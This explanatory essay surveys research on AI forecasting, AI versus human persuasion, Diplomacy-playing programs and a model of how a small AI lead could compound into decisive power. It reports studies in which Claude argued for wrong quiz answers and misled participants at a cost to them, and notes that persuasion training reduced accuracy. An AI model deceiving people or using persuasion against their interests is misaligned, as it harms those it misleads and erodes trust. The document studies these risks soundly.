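Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters on the test receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August, most of them AI systems. Of those with enough results, 442 would have scored better by copying the price. None convincingly beat the price, though the top AI system and the superforecasters came close. Either prices are hard to improve on or the test has too few questions to detect a small improvement.

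These results are consistent with a ceiling on forecasting accuracy not far above the best human teams, at least for questions about the next few months. They would also fit the early stages of AI overtaking people, and we can only distinguish the two with results from more seasons.

Even if AI forecasts are no more accurate than human ones, they are much cheaper and faster. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organisation that could get equally good forecasts immediately could use them for thousands of decisions it now makes by guesswork.

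For strategy, however, the most useful forecasts are conditional. A government may want to know how likely war is if it imposes sanctions and if it doesn't. It will do only one of these, so nobody can score both forecasts. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still have to test in AI.

### Persuasion by people and by AI

AI has a clearer lead in persuasion, at least when people lose nothing by changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

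The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders in each of these groups won up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in participants' ratings, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics:

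| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by one point, which may have been chance. Go professionals improved once they could study a program's calculations, but they had years to do it.

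Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, people and AI systems that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

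This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed seldom matters outside tasks like chess. But the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared expert when both wrote the same amount, which gives them some support. People may be close to the limit of how persuasive a short message can be.

Writing more also has a limit, because people have to read it. In this experiment, making about three times as many claims was associated with four more points of persuasion. If that pattern continued, another four points would take about 110 claims. At the AI's usual length per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words, which would take more than 20 minutes to read, while the conversation lasts only 14 minutes.

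Better training may be a more promising way to make AI persuasive than bigger models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

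The persuasive effects in the 2026 study faded over time. At follow-up, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. A campaign would therefore have to keep reaching the same people to maintain its effect, and access to an audience may matter more than skill.

These results may not carry over to other settings. The participants had agreed to the conversations and didn't know the people trying to persuade them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that differences in context explained much of the variation between earlier studies, some of which had found no advantage for AI.

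### Persuading people against their interests

People lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy, so the trials above don't test the second prediction. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p, compared with an unrelated conversation.

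Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test, in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, so a donation is poor evidence that an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. A person who gives 21p to help children may simply want to help them.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real test. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned more if they succeeded.

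| Quiz takers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |

Claude did about twice as much harm as the human persuaders, and the quiz takers lost money by believing it. Its advantage was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. After a quiz taker stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of questions on which they went along with it fell from 73% to 61%. Nothing similar happened with human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over human persuaders, though it was better than they were at misleading quiz takers.

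Whether this contradicts the prediction depends on what acting against one's own interest means. The quiz takers wanted the right answer but were wrong about what it was. Fraud works the same way, so the result matters for safety, but persuading someone to do something they know will hurt them is different. The stakes were also small, and the human persuaders were paid volunteers from the internet rather than trained experts. A stronger test would combine the quiz's financial penalty with persuaders as skilled as the debaters, though no ethical experiment could put someone's savings or safety at stake.

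### Diplomacy and war games

The board game Diplomacy combines forecasting, persuasion and conflict. Seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta reported in *Science* that its program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 14.3% for an equal share, and it ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a planning system. Meta kept its planning close to human play because a program that learns only by playing copies of itself can develop habits that human allies don't understand.

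Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) analysed later games and found that it outplayed people but was still poor at deceiving and persuading them. Today's language models are much better at persuasion in short conversations. But a Diplomacy player has to keep persuading the same few people, including any it has just betrayed. Claude's advantage in the quiz shrank after people caught it arguing for a wrong answer.

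The programs that have since beaten top human players at Stratego and Generals.io didn't have to negotiate. The games that armed forces use to rehearse crises are closer to reality, but it's hard to tell who played better, because nobody knows which decisions would have worked. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument because so much of it is secret.

### How a small lead could grow

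A company that makes slightly better decisions earns more, and can spend the extra money on better staff and more computers. An army that wins a battle may gain ground that makes the next one easier to win. If advantages build on each other, even a small lead in skill might eventually become decisive.

A simple contest shows when this works. Two sides start with ten units of resources each. In every round the winner takes one unit from the loser, until one side has all 20. In the first version, the more skilled side always has the same chance of winning a round. In the second, resources help too:

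odds of winning a round = skill × (own units / opponent's units)

With a skill of 1.22, the better side has a 55% chance of winning when resources are equal. If it gets ahead in resources, 15 units to 5, its chance rises to 79%.

| Chance of winning a round with equal resources | Chance of taking everything if resources don't help | Chance of taking everything if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 69% | 57% |
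| 55% | 88% | 67% |
| 60% | 98% | 81% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

In both versions, a small advantage in each round becomes a larger one overall. But the more skilled side wins less often in the version where resources help, because compounding favours whoever is ahead, and early on that may be the luckier side. A few unlucky rounds can put the better player too far behind for skill to make up the difference, just as a large enough head start lets a weaker chess player beat a much stronger program.

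The stronger side's chance of winning overall depends on how much is at stake in each round. If each side starts with 100 units instead of ten, each round initially risks only 1% of its resources. A side with a 55% chance of winning a round when resources are equal then takes everything 92% of the time, even if having more resources improves a side's odds, because luck has time to even out. Trading, advertising and cyberattacks can involve thousands of small contests, while a few large ones may decide a war.

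Compounding can also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the better side has reached 15 units when its opponent matches its skill. The better side still has a 99% chance of taking everything if resources help, compared with 75% if they don't. An AI system that was ahead only briefly could therefore have a lasting effect if its owner had time to turn that lead into resources.

### Opponents who respond

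The contest leaves out most of what opponents do when they are losing, such as joining forces. Suppose the side with a skill of 1.22 has 12 units of resources and faces two rivals with 8 each. It has a 65% chance of winning a round against either rival alone, but only 48% if they combine their resources. In Diplomacy, players have a reason to join forces against someone who is visibly winning. A more persuasive AI might keep its rivals from allying, so a coalition is less reliable protection against an opponent that is good at both planning and persuasion.

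Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the comparison in which opponents also use AI. If both sides have equally good systems, the advantage in skill disappears. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then move to the companies that supply the systems, since they could decide which positions their models will argue for. Access may also be unequal, because the richest companies, campaigns and governments can afford the best systems, though cheap AI could help a small charity compete with much larger organisations.

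How people will adapt is harder to predict. The quiz takers learned to distrust Claude within ten questions, while eight hours of coaching barely helped the debaters compete with an AI. People may find it easier to resist a better opponent than to match one. But someone who stops listening to AI will also miss its good advice.

Another reply is that real conflicts give an AI few chances to practise. There are few wars to learn from, each differs from the last, and nobody can replay one to see whether a different decision would have been better. Self-play would require an accurate simulation of how people behave.

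This lack of practice also limits people. Generals and diplomats have seen few major crises and can't replay them, so their decisions may be much further from the best possible than chess champions' moves were. An AI's lead in conflict would then depend on how well it could transfer skills from tasks with plenty of feedback, such as short-term forecasting, to decisions with hardly any.
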